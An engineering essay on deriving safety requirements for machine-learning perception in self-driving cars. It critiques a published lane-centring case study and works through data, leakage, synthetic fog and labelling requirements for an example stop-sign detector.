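- Recall above 0.910.
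- Precision above 0.995.
- An average mean squared error below 0.66 metres in the position of correctly detected markings.

Their traceability table connects these targets to the component requirements:

| What the component requirement controls | Model targets derived from it |
|---|---|
| Position error | Accuracy, recall, precision, squared error |
| False markings | Recall, precision |
| Missed markings | Recall, precision |
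| Long runs of frames without a detected marking | Recall, precision, squared error |

Each link refers to a paragraph that gives the reason for it. This is more useful than an arrow between two boxes because a reader who doubts a target can check its derivation.

The metrics still omit some of what the hazard analysis found. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider a false marking more dangerous when it is closer than the real one than when it is farther away, but precision counts both errors equally. A team could keep the distinction by setting a separate limit for false markings that are closer than the real one.

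### Checking the accuracy target

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the accuracy target from a requirement that the probability of failure over 143 frames stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They assume that errors in successive frames are related and use a growth factor of 1.05. They report that the probability of an error in one frame must then be below 0.027, so accuracy must be at least 0.973.

They describe this model without printing its equation. The following reconstruction reproduces their result, with p as the probability of an error in the initial frame:

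p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The solution is p = 0.027. However, from about frame 75 onward the factors are greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability, and the last one is about 27. If the factors stop growing when they reach 1, the limit rises to 0.24. Other assumptions about how errors persist give very different limits:

| Assumption about successive errors | Highest error probability per frame | Lowest accuracy |
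|---|---|---|
| They grow by 1.05 per frame without a cap, which matches the published figure | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| They grow by 1.05 per frame and stop at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| They are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| An error that begins always lasts for all 143 frames | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

If the reconstruction is right, the missing cap errs on the safe side, making the target stricter than the stated assumptions require. The growth factor is the larger problem, because Shahbeigi and colleagues give no data for it. The same equation gives a limit of 0.053 with a factor of 1.04 and 0.014 with a factor of 1.06. Allowing the car a thousand times as many failures raises the limit only from 0.027 to 0.028. The accuracy target therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed growth factor rather than on how safe the car has to be.

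Engineers could measure how long errors persist instead of assuming it. Suppose the detector is wrong in 2.7 per cent of frames, and after a wrong frame the next one is wrong with probability q. The probability that the detector is wrong in every frame of a given stretch of 143 is then 0.027 × q¹⁴². To keep this below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, q must be below about 0.88, so errors must last less than nine frames on average, or under a tenth of a second. The car takes about a third of a second to pass ten metres of worn paint. If errors last that long on average, the probability is about 3 in 10,000, half a million times the limit.

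Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures are certain to persist, such as those caused by gaps in the data. They require developers to eliminate these failures and to go back through the safety process whenever testers can reproduce a failure. The rule addresses the right danger, but it is hard to reconcile with an accuracy target that tolerates errors in 11 per cent of frames, because a model's errors are repeatable and testers could reproduce most of them.

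The 11 per cent comes from the last adjustment, where Shahbeigi and colleagues lower the accuracy target from 0.973 to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite offline validation results and other safeguards in the car's design as justification, but give no figures for either. A reviewer would need to know what the safeguards are and how often they catch the detector's errors.

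### The other three targets

The limit on frames without a detected marking rests on the opposite assumption about persistence. Shahbeigi and colleagues require fewer than 94 such frames in a row and conclude that the probability of a frame having no detected marking must be at most 0.798. This is the value for which 0.798⁹⁴ equals 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the calculation treats the frames as independent. They are not independent when the markings themselves are missing. Thirty metres without paint produce about 97 frames in a row without a marking, so even a perfect detector would exceed the limit. To control that case, the engineers have to restrict the ODD or give the car another way to find its lane.

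Shahbeigi and colleagues derive recall and precision targets by exploring combinations of errors that respect the 0.798 limit and the earlier limit of 0.027. Meeting these targets doesn't guarantee that a model stays within the 0.027 limit. If nearly every frame contains a marking, as on a well-kept highway, a model that only just meets the targets, with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995, can be wrong in 9.4 per cent of its answers.

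If testers calculate accuracy, recall and precision from the same counts, any model that meets the recall and precision targets will have an accuracy of at least about 0.906. The separate accuracy target of 0.889 therefore excludes no additional models.

The position target limits mean squared error to "0.66 m", which is ambiguous because mean squared error in position is measured in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, the typical error can be 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres that perception may be off for any length of time. If it means the square root of the mean squared error, the typical error can be at most 0.66 metres, but an average doesn't show how long a large error lasts. A detector that is off by 0.1 metres in 90% of its frames and by 2 metres in the other 10% meets the target under either interpretation. In an hour of driving, the 2-metre errors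 would total six minutes, and the car could be in the next lane for all of that time.

The case study is still useful to the stop-sign team. It connects a hazard to a model's metrics in enough detail for others to find the weak steps, which few published examples do. The team can reuse its syntax and traceability table but should derive its own numbers, starting with recordings that show how long the detector's errors last.

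### Robustness as a list of conditions

A detector can meet its targets on an average day but fail in fog, so under AMLAS a model needs at least two kinds of requirement. *Performance requirements* set the level of performance it must reach, and *robustness requirements* set the range of input variation over which it must maintain that level. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require the mAP of 0.90 to hold as weather, light and the state of the sign vary within set ranges. Domain experts choose the features and ranges.

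This wording doesn't specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in every condition or only across all conditions combined. An average over all conditions can hide a failure in fog, just as overall recall can hide the compressed model's poor detection of distant signs.

In the lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues use a better method. They divide the ODD into *partial operational domains*, each describing one set of conditions, and attach performance requirements to each. They start with a single domain, such as a sunny highway, then change one attribute to create the next, such as the same highway in rain. They continue until the domains together cover every part of the ODD that matters to the model. Road surface quality matters because it affects lane detection, while air temperature may not. The engineers record the attributes they exclude so that a reviewer can compare the attribute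 list with the whole ODD.

The study's four targets apply only to the starting domain, and the values for rain or darkness have yet to be derived. Coverage also needs care when domains are merged. In the published illustration, a domain with sun and one with rain combine into a single tree that lists both. A tree built this way could list fog from one domain and darkness from another, even if no domain combined the two. Fog at night may well be the worst case for the stop-sign team, so the team should list that combination explicitly.

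Setting the level of a robustness requirement is a separate decision. Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a model should recognise an object in a distorted image if a human driver still can. Testers can establish this limit by experiment. It is less helpful in fog so thick that drivers also miss the sign, where the car may have to slow down regardless of what its detector can do.

### How far practice has come

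Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) reviewed the proposal by Hu and colleagues, along with many others, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, the survey that preceded the lane-centring study. They found that most research on requirements for machine learning doesn't treat the model as part of a larger system. They also found no agreed formal definition of robustness, which may mean resistance to image noise in computer vision research and resistance to typing errors in language research.

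The survey found few concrete solutions for traceability. One method uses a matrix to link six kinds of model, including an STPA and a safety case, but its developers don't explain why the linked elements belong together. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding a *satisfaction argument* to each link, a short explanation of why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. In the stop-sign example, the argument would have to explain why an mAP of 0.90 keeps false detections below 1 per cent, and anyone who tried to write it would probably notice the gap. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also note that AMLAS specifies what developers should demonstrate but gives little detail on how to write the requirements.

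The survey also cites work showing that recall alone doesn't determine whether a model is safe. One suggested remedy is to adjust metrics for the size of the test sample, how well the data cover the domain, and whether the model's confidence matches its actual success rate. This gives a more cautious estimate but doesn't identify which errors affect the car's safety.

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides the car's risk budget differently, separating uncertainty about whether an object exists from uncertainty about its state, such as its position. It uses a Bayesian model to set limits for existence and a model of collision severity to set limits for state. Missing a stop sign and misjudging its position would therefore have separate limits, which a single mean average precision (mAP) target can't provide.

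The same work divides requirements among components using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that credits each contributor with its average added benefit over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a camera alone would catch 90 per cent of stop signs, a map alone 80 per cent, and both together 98 per cent. The camera adds 90 points if it comes first and 18 if it comes after the map, so its share is the average, 54. The map's share is 44. The rule divides the total consistently, but the shares are only as accurate as the estimate for the two together, which again depends on whether they fail on the same signs.

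Requirements can also expose problems before anyone measures a model's performance. *Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) assessed the perception system of Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system, for use on a 3.4-kilometre stretch of the A270 highway in the Netherlands. The assessors described the operational design domain (ODD), analysed hazards and rated their risks to obtain safety goals for the car. They used fault trees to derive component goals from these, then wrote separate requirements for conventional software and for machine learning. For each requirement, they named design choices that could satisfy it, searched Apollo's published material for them, and recorded a verdict with reasons.

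Apollo fulfilled 38 of the 58 requirements at the design level. A pass at this level means the assessors found a suitable provision in the design, not that the provision works often enough, so the result isn't a safety score of 66 per cent. The 20 failures are more informative because they show where the design lacked a provision the assessors thought necessary for even this short stretch of road. Apollo's developers could act on those findings without first deciding whether a detector's recall should be 0.91 or 0.95.

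## Requirements on the data

The training images serve as part of the detector's specification, so its engineers have to write down which signs, cameras, roads and weather the images must cover. If the detector must recognise a sign when a branch hides half of it, the data lead has to supply images of half-hidden signs rather than give that instruction to a programmer.

Under AMLAS, developers support two claims: that data meeting the requirements would be good enough to develop a safe model, and that the data do meet them. The second is much easier to check. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the sample requirement that a real-world test set shall include at least 2,200 frames. Reviewers can check this by counting, but a test set could meet it with 73 seconds of driving along a single street, recorded at 30 frames a second. The paper also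 calls for reviewers to trace the requirement to one on the AI system, and at that point someone should ask why 2,200 frames are enough.

AMLAS sorts data requirements by four properties. The table applies them to the stop-sign detector, with wording and figures invented for this example. Under accuracy, it includes only errors from sensors and processing, because wrong labels are covered in the labelling cluster.

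| Property | Hazard cause it controls | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Training images differ from those the car's camera takes | Every image shall come from the production camera at its production height, or from a camera for which recall on the same signs differs by at most 1 percentage point | Camera records; recordings from both cameras on one car |
| Completeness | Some conditions in the ODD have too few examples | Each pair of conditions that can occur together, such as thick fog and darkness, shall have at least 50 different stop signs, recorded on at least 10 days | Counts of signs and dates for each pair |
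| Balance | Training favours common signs over stop signs | The training set shall contain at least 3,000 different stop signs, and no other class shall have more than three times as many | Counts of different signs in each class |
| Accuracy | Recording or processing distorts images or positions | Camera and position clocks shall agree within 5 milliseconds, and the training computers and the car shall produce identical pixels from the same raw image | Clock logs for every drive; a comparison on 1,000 reference images |

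### Relevance

Data are relevant if they represent the environment and system in which the detector will work. In the stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues, the images must be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera. The evidence is that the development camera has comparable characteristics and the same resolution. Two such cameras can still differ in colour reproduction, exposure or mounting height. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) warns that algorithms trained on passenger-car data may transfer less well to other viewpoints. Recording the same signs with both cameras would show how much the images differ.

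The second requirement is that the images show only signs found on UK roads. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes those with irrelevant signs. This meets the requirement as worded, but the remaining images still show German roads, where traffic drives on the right and stop signs usually stand on that side. A detector trained on them may be worse at finding signs on the left, where they usually stand in the UK. Mirroring the images would move the signs to the left but reverse the word "STOP".

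### Completeness

Complete data include the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that the detector will meet. Ashmore and colleagues divide these conditions into normal operation, failures elsewhere in the system, and attacks. For example, a fly on the lens is part of normal operation, while a cracked lens is a failure. A team that lists only weather conditions will probably not collect images of either.

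Weather, light and sign condition can combine in 1,728 ways. If the data set only has to contain every pair of levels, the team has 183 pairs to collect, and each image covers 15 of them. But such a data set may have no images that combine three difficult conditions. Paterson and colleagues name fog, a partly hidden sign and low light as a challenging combination, and a data set can contain every pair of these without an image that has all three. The team should therefore list the triples it already knows to be dangerous.

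Completeness also covers only the listed features. Paterson and colleagues do not list snow, so a data set with no snow-covered signs can count as complete unless someone treats snow as obscuration.

### What engineers find hard to specify

The table's figures of 50 signs and 10 days are invented, and engineers in industry have trouble setting real ones. For *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. The participants included developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academics with industry experience. The five companies in the sample included a carmaker, a developer of automatic driving and a telecommunications firm.

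The researchers marked 117 statements about training data and 77 about runtime monitors, and sorted them into 14 preliminary themes. A focus group of 13 researchers from industry and academia then added three. The resulting 17 challenges fall into six groups:

- missing guidelines for selecting data
- an unclear design domain
- unsuitable safety standards
- little insight into how models reach their decisions
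- missing conditions for runtime checks
- the computing time and memory that monitors need

Six interviewees said that requirements on data variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another had instructions to collect data under varying weather conditions but didn't know what that meant. Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing ML models.

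Ten interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Three members of the focus group were also interviewees, so that check was not fully independent. The complaint about standards may also be out of date, since ISO/PAS 8800 was still emerging at the time.

### Balanced data and real frequencies

The proportion of data that should be recorded in darkness depends on what the data are for. In training, balancing the classes is meant to give those with few examples more influence on the result. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the team discards surplus speed-limit signs to meet the rule requiring equal numbers of every road sign. Their general guidance is more sensible, since it requires only enough samples of each class to meet the safety requirements.

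Copying images can balance the image counts across classes, but it adds no new examples. If a team has 40 stop signs and copies their images until it has 3,000, the detector still learns from only 40 signs, so the table counts different signs, not images. Even when the classes are balanced, the data within a class can be imbalanced, for example if all 3,000 stop signs were photographed in sunshine.

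To estimate risk, engineers need to know how often each condition occurs on the road. Suppose one approach in 200 is in fog, and the detector misses 0.1 per cent of signs in clear air and 10 per cent in fog. On the road, it misses about 0.15 per cent of signs overall. On a test set with equal numbers of foggy and clear approaches, it misses about 5 per cent, which overstates the risk by a factor of about 34. A test set of 10,000 signs that matches the road gives the right average but contains only 50 foggy signs, too few to measure the miss rate in fog accurately. Engineers should therefore collect extra foggy signs, measure the miss rate in each condition separately, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

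Balanced training can also make a detector report stop signs too often. Suppose that, when stop signs and advertising boards are equally common, a blurred red patch is four times as likely to come from a stop sign as from a board. Stop signs then account for 80 per cent of such patches in a balanced training set, but only about 7 per cent (4 in 54) on roads with 50 boards for every stop sign. Engineers should therefore set the detector's confidence threshold using data in which signs and boards are as common as they are on real roads.

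Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a way to measure the match for learned components in aircraft. For each level of a condition, P is the share that engineers expect in operation and Q is the share in the data. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* adds up the differences:

D = Σ P × log(P ÷ Q)

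It is zero when the shares match exactly. Stefani and colleagues suggest treating a value below 0.05 as excellent and a value of 0.5 or more as a failure. If a level has no data, they set its share to one in a million to keep the result finite.

Suppose fog occurs on one approach in 200. Using natural logarithms, the measure gives a failing score of 0.66 to a data set with fog in half its images. It rates a data set with no fog as excellent, at 0.04, because fog is so rare on the road that leaving it out barely affects the score. Stefani and colleagues follow this check with a separate one for completeness, which would detect the missing fog. A team that used only the first check could reject the better training set and accept the one without fog.

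Verification data serve a third purpose, finding failures. Paterson and colleagues say these data need not be balanced or complete and should over-represent difficult but realistic cases. The average score on such a set therefore doesn't estimate risk on the road.

### Whether coverage predicts safety

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects evidence that no safety gaps exist within the operational design domain (ODD). According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking the data in each. Ten conditions with ten levels each would produce ten billion boxes. Stefani and colleagues say that how to demonstrate sufficient coverage in practice is largely unresolved.

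A full set of boxes would matter only if coverage predicts how safely the detector performs. Recent experiments suggest that whether it does depends heavily on the condition. *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained detectors on images taken only by day or only by night, and they performed best when the test images matched. Matching made almost no difference for cloudy weather, where the detector scored 63.9 per cent with matched training and test weather and 63.7 per cent without. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared clear weather, fog, rain and night, and found detection least stable at night. A coverage score that treats all conditions equally would count a lack of cloudy images as heavily as a lack of night images.

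These results concern detection scores, not how often a car fails to stop. A direct test would train perhaps 20 detectors on data sets with different coverage, run each on the same recorded approaches to stop signs, and check whether detectors trained with better coverage missed fewer signs throughout an approach. Without such a test, a coverage measure is useful for finding gaps in the data, but high coverage is weak evidence of safety.

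### Sensors and processing

Small recording errors can use up a safety margin. If the clocks of the camera and the position sensor differ by 50 milliseconds, a car at 80 km/h travels 1.1 metres between the two readings. The detector is allowed to misplace a sign by at most 1.2 metres, so this error in the training data alone would use up nearly all of the allowance. More data from the same car wouldn't help, because the error is always in the same direction.

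Image processing can cause similar problems. Abbaspour and colleagues advise teams to compress training, validation and test images in the same way to keep the sets comparable. A team can follow this advice and still get misleading results if the car passes uncompressed images to the detector. The table therefore requires teams to compare the datasets with images from the car. This comparison can also mislead if the reference images come from a new camera and the cameras on the road have drifted out of focus.

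### Keeping training and test images apart

AMLAS separates three sets of data. Developers use *development data* to train and tune models and *internal test data* to choose among the candidates. Other people must collect and manage the *verification data*, and developers submit a model for testing on it only when they consider the model fit for release.

The third set is necessary because the best candidate's score on the data used to choose it tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true recall of 90 per cent, and the team tests them on 200 signs. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 94 per cent by luck. Verification scores also become inflated, though more slowly, if a team keeps retraining after failed verification and testing on the same images.

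*Data leakage* occurs when training gives the model information it would not have in use. Splitting video frames at random can cause it, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 80 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car moves only 74 centimetres between frames. If a team randomly assigns 70 per cent of the frames to training and the rest to testing, 91 per cent of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A detector can then score well in testing by memorising a junction that appears in both sets.

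Overlap between training and test data can greatly inflate measured performance. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) trained detectors to find rubbish in rivers. When the researchers replaced a random split with one that kept similar frames together, one detector's mean average precision fell from 0.672 to 0.261. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that more than 80 per cent of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, lay within 5 metres of a training sample. Some methods for drawing road maps from sensor data lost more than 45 points of mean average precision when the training and test data came from separate areas.

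Training on earlier frames and testing on later ones is not enough to prevent inflated test scores. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compared three splits for a model that separates the colours of surfaces from the light falling on them. The model scored 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 on unseen scenes. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the 1.49-decibel inflation between the random split and unseen scenes.

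For the stop-sign detector, a suitable requirement is that no sign, and no road within 200 metres of it, shall appear in more than one of the three sets. The team can use position records to show that it has met this requirement. But all three sets could still come from the same two foggy mornings, and Abbaspour and colleagues also count data drawn only from identical environments as a breach of independence. They recommend stratified random sampling, which keeps the mix of conditions similar across sets, but this is safe only if the team samples whole locations or drives rather than single frames.

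Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. All six who worked directly on data and models had encountered leakage, in industry or in personal and academic projects. One had mixed the images from several vehicles and split them 70 to 30 at random. The two designers and two verification engineers had never encountered it, and one designer did not consider leakage in their work. This difference in knowledge is risky because verification engineers rely on the split. The practitioners recommended a fixed evaluation set from different locations and an automatic similarity check before anyone adds images.

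### Rare cases and synthetic images

Some signs are too rare to collect by ordinary driving. Suppose one stop sign in 10,000 is a temporary one held by a road worker, and the team wants 100 examples. It would have to record a million stop signs, which would take 20 million miles of driving at 50 signs per 1,000 miles. Asking colleagues to hold signs on a test track is much cheaper, but the detector may learn to rely on the track's background.

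Cars already on the road are another source of data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop in which a company flags wrong predictions, corrects the labels and retrains the model. To find signs that the detector missed, the company needs other evidence, such as a map or a driver braking.

Teams can also make images. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the data contain too little heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic samples. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, add fog to clear images using a physical model. For each pixel, they estimate the distance d and mix the original colour J with the colour A of the fog:

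new colour = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

The coefficient β sets the density of the fog. At 0.03 per metre, a sign 20 metres away keeps 55 per cent of its original colour, and one 80 metres away keeps 9 per cent.

In 440 comparisons, people preferred these images to an established method's 93 per cent of the time. Detectors trained on mixed fog densities did about as well with 75 per cent of the images as detectors trained on one density with all of them. But the gain in real fog was small. When Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog with the usual settings, the detectors did worse than with real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times higher, the gain was at most 0.0117 in mean average precision. Images that look real to people may therefore do little to improve a detector.

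Adding fog to a clear scene also leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Mohamed and Huang note that real fog usually keeps vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, and drivers who do go out switch on their lights. If the team uses the same software to make training and test images, the detector may learn only that software's version of fog. A sound requirement would allow synthetic images in training only if they improve results on real ones, and would have the team report synthetic and real test results separately.

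Synthetic images are better for isolating the effect of one condition. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detectors on the same scenes with and without bad weather. Bad weather increased missed drones much more than false reports. If the same is true of stop-sign detectors, fog mainly raises the risk of entering a junction without stopping.

### Provenance and changes after approval

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from and what people did to them. For each image, the stop-sign team should record the supplier, camera, place, time and every processing step. The team needs the place to check for leakage and the camera to show relevance.

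Provenance also matters for security. Ashmore and colleagues warn that malicious entries in a data set can create a *backdoor*, which makes a model behave as an attacker wants on particular inputs. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker and label them as speed-limit signs. A detector trained on them would then misread stop signs with that sticker but otherwise work normally. Because detecting backdoors is an unsolved problem, Ashmore and colleagues advise teams to use trustworthy sources and protect data in transit. A complete record from a supplier is still weak evidence if the supplier bought the images from someone it can't identify.

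Approval should apply to one fixed version of the data set. The team can store a digital fingerprint of every file to detect later changes, and record which version trained each model. Before approving a new version, the team should repeat the checks that the change could affect. For example, deleting images after a privacy complaint may leave fewer than 50 signs for one pair of conditions, even though the total hardly changes.

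Adding images can do more damage than deleting them. If the team adds 5,000 foggy images, shuffles the whole set and again assigns 70 per cent to training, about 70 per cent of the older images in the new test set will have been in the old training set. If the team then continues training the old model instead of starting afresh, the detector will already have learned from those images, and its test score will be too high. The team should therefore assign new images to the existing sets by location, and should never move images that a model has trained on into a set that tests its successors.

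## Requirements on labelling

The label counts as the right answer in both training and testing, so a missing box distorts both, as it did for the distant signs in fog. This can happen even if the images meet every requirement on the data, and counting signs, dates and weather conditions won't reveal it.

### How labels are made

The team first writes instructions that define the classes and explain how to draw boxes. Labellers, who often work for another company, apply them to each image. In many projects a model proposes the boxes and the labellers correct them, which is called *pre-labelling*. Reviewers then check some or all of the results. Errors can arise at each step:

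| Step | What can go wrong | Effect on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They don't explain how to treat hidden objects | One labeller boxes the visible half, another the whole octagon |
| Labelling | A tired labeller overlooks small objects | A distant sign has no box |
| Pre-labelling | The labeller accepts a wrong proposal | The sign keeps the class "no entry" |
| Review | The reviewer looks only at existing boxes | The missing box stays missing |

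*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) identifies 18 types of annotation error from interviews with 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes. One interviewee had worked with a list of classes from the United States that didn't include trams. Another objected to 140-page instructions. The researchers dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list may omit rare but dangerous errors.

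A companion study, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), describes how companies manage the instructions. One interviewee warned that labellers differ in how they interpret a rule to mark "only visible parts". Under time pressure, one team cut its manual checks from 10 to 5 per cent of the labels. Another team couldn't trace problems to the version of the instructions that had caused them, so the stop-sign team should record the version with every batch.

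Pre-labelling saves work, but people sometimes accept suggestions they should reject. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, medical experts made an estimate and then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate must have been higher when the advice was wrong. In 29 other assessments, the advice led them to correct a mistake.

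The design of the labelling task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people missed more errors when they had to correct each one they marked. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) found that labellers edited boxes less often when the software marked them as low in uncertainty. This is efficient if the model's uncertainty estimates are right, but it makes labellers more likely to leave errors in boxes wrongly marked as low in uncertainty.

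Reviewers who check one labeller's work at a time soon form an opinion of that person, and *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that they may then overlook mistakes. Mixing several labellers' work and hiding their names should reduce this bias.

### How many labels are wrong

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four widely used data sets, including the street scenes in KITTI and Cityscapes. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. The table counts only errors involving objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly clear, as a share of the original labels:

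| Data set | Missing box | Badly placed box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

When Penquitt and colleagues included smaller and less clear objects, the number of missing boxes rose to 57.4 per cent of the number of original labels in KITTI and 8.4 per cent in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure overstates the number of labelling mistakes because the dataset's creators deliberately left some regions unlabelled. Small objects still matter here because the detector has to find distant signs.

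*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025) reports labelling errors in its own data set of traffic signs on Indian roads at night. The first round of labelling had missed 3.12 per cent of the signs, and 0.47 per cent of the class labels were wrong. Mishra and Lone found both kinds of error when they checked the data set, and corrected them.

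### Errors that repeat

A random labelling error could happen on any image, such as when a tired labeller misses a sign. If labellers draw boxes around 97 of 100 similar signs, the detector will probably still learn to find them. A systematic error affects the same kind of image every time, so the detector learns to repeat it.

An annotation error can also spread to other images. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) reports that a single cut-off annotation in a data set on dirty camera lenses affected the next 685 images. One expert cleaned the whole data set to avoid disagreements between experts. This makes the labels more consistent, but any misunderstanding by that expert becomes a systematic error.

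Systematic errors can be deliberate choices that suit one purpose but not another. Mishra and Lone put broken, rusted and vandalised signs in a class called "tampered", and signs they couldn't identify in a class called "unknown". These classes may be useful for research on sign recognition, but a car still has to stop at a rusty stop sign. A detector trained on them would label the sign "tampered", and this would count as correct in testing.

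### What label errors do to test results

Suppose the stop-sign team tests whether the detector correctly answers "stop sign" or "no stop sign" for each image. The detector is wrong in 1 per cent of images and the labels are wrong in 3 per cent, which is close to the rate of missed signs that Mishra and Lone found. If the errors are independent, the detector and the labels disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

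0.01 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0394

The test gives an error rate of 3.94 per cent, almost four times the true rate. This overestimate is wasteful, but it is safer than an underestimate.

Suppose that the 3 per cent of wrong labels are all signs half hidden by branches, and that a second detector has learned to ignore these signs too. It also makes mistakes in another 1 per cent of images, where the labels are right, so its true error rate is 4 per cent but its error rate measured against the labels is only 1 per cent. A team that chose the detector with the lower measured error rate would install this one, although it is wrong four times as often as the first.

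If m is the detector's error rate, l the label error rate, and b the share of images in which both are wrong, the measured error rate is m + l − 2b. This is lower than m when b is more than half of l, so a test understates the error rate of any detector that repeats more than half of the label errors.

KITTI may show this effect on real data. Penquitt and colleagues tested three detectors trained on KITTI's original labels against both those labels and new ones. The detectors' average precision was between 65 and 79 per cent on the original labels but about 27 per cent on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not tuned to KITTI, rose from 29 to 39 per cent and overtook all three. Label mistakes don't explain the whole fall, because part of it reflects regions that KITTI's makers chose not to label. On Cityscapes, where the new labels differed less from the old ones, the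 trained detectors scored slightly better on the new labels.

### Requirements for the stop-sign detector

Companies have few shared standards for labelling. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) found that partners in the car industry had no settled way to agree on annotation metrics, and one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees still complained that there was no universal benchmark. The requirements below are therefore examples, and their limits are invented. They add to R-21, which requires a box around every sign, legible or not.

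| ID | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R-22 | Each box shall enclose the sign's whole outline, including any hidden part. If labellers can't determine the outline, they shall mark the sign "uncertain". |
| R-23 | The centre of each box shall be within 0.3 metres of the sign's true centre, measured sideways at the sign's distance. |
| R-24 | Two people shall independently label 10 per cent of the images in each weather condition, with a kappa of at least 0.8. |
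| R-25 | An audit of each weather condition shall show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 per cent of images have a label error. |

**Hidden signs.** R-22 matters most if the car estimates distance from the size of the box. Suppose a branch hides half the width of a sign 40 metres away. If the detector has learned to box only the visible half, the car estimates the distance as 80 metres and brakes too late. Labellers can usually complete the outline of a stop sign because it is a regular octagon. The team should report results for "uncertain" signs separately, since dropping them would remove the hardest cases from the test.

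Paterson and colleagues have the same rule on hidden signs and support it with staff training and random checks of the boxes. The training they describe covers partly hidden vehicles, so a reviewer should ask whether it also covered signs.

**Box error.** R-23 gives labelling a quarter of the 1.2 metres by which the detector may misplace a sign. What this means in pixels depends on distance. For a sign 75 centimetres wide and a camera in which it appears 9.4 pixels wide at 80 metres, the limits are:

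| Distance | Width of the sign | Largest sideways error | Largest error in width if the car uses it to judge distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 37.5 pixels | 15 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 40 m | 18.8 pixels | 7.5 pixels | 0.14 pixels |
| 80 m | 9.4 pixels | 3.8 pixels | 0.04 pixels |

Labellers can meet the sideways limits, but nobody can draw a box to within 0.04 pixels. If the car has to place distant signs to within 1.2 metres, it needs another way to measure distance, such as lidar or a map. The table also shows why a fixed pixel limit is a poor requirement. An interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study mentioned clients who ask for a 10-pixel margin, which is wider than a sign 80 metres away.

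**Agreement.** *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p₀ is the share of cases in which they agree and pₑ the share expected by chance, then:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two people look at 1,000 image patches. Both see a stop sign in 40, neither sees one in 930, and each sees one in 15 patches where the other doesn't. They agree in 97 per cent of cases. But each says "stop sign" only 5.5 per cent of the time, so they would agree in 0.055² + 0.945², or 89.6 per cent, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71, which fails R-24. Kappa is easy to confuse with percentage agreement. Saeeda and colleagues, for instance, equate the kappa of 0.8 for their coding of the interviews with 80 per cent agreement. In the stop-sign example, a kappa of 0.8 would require agreement in about 98 per cent of cases.

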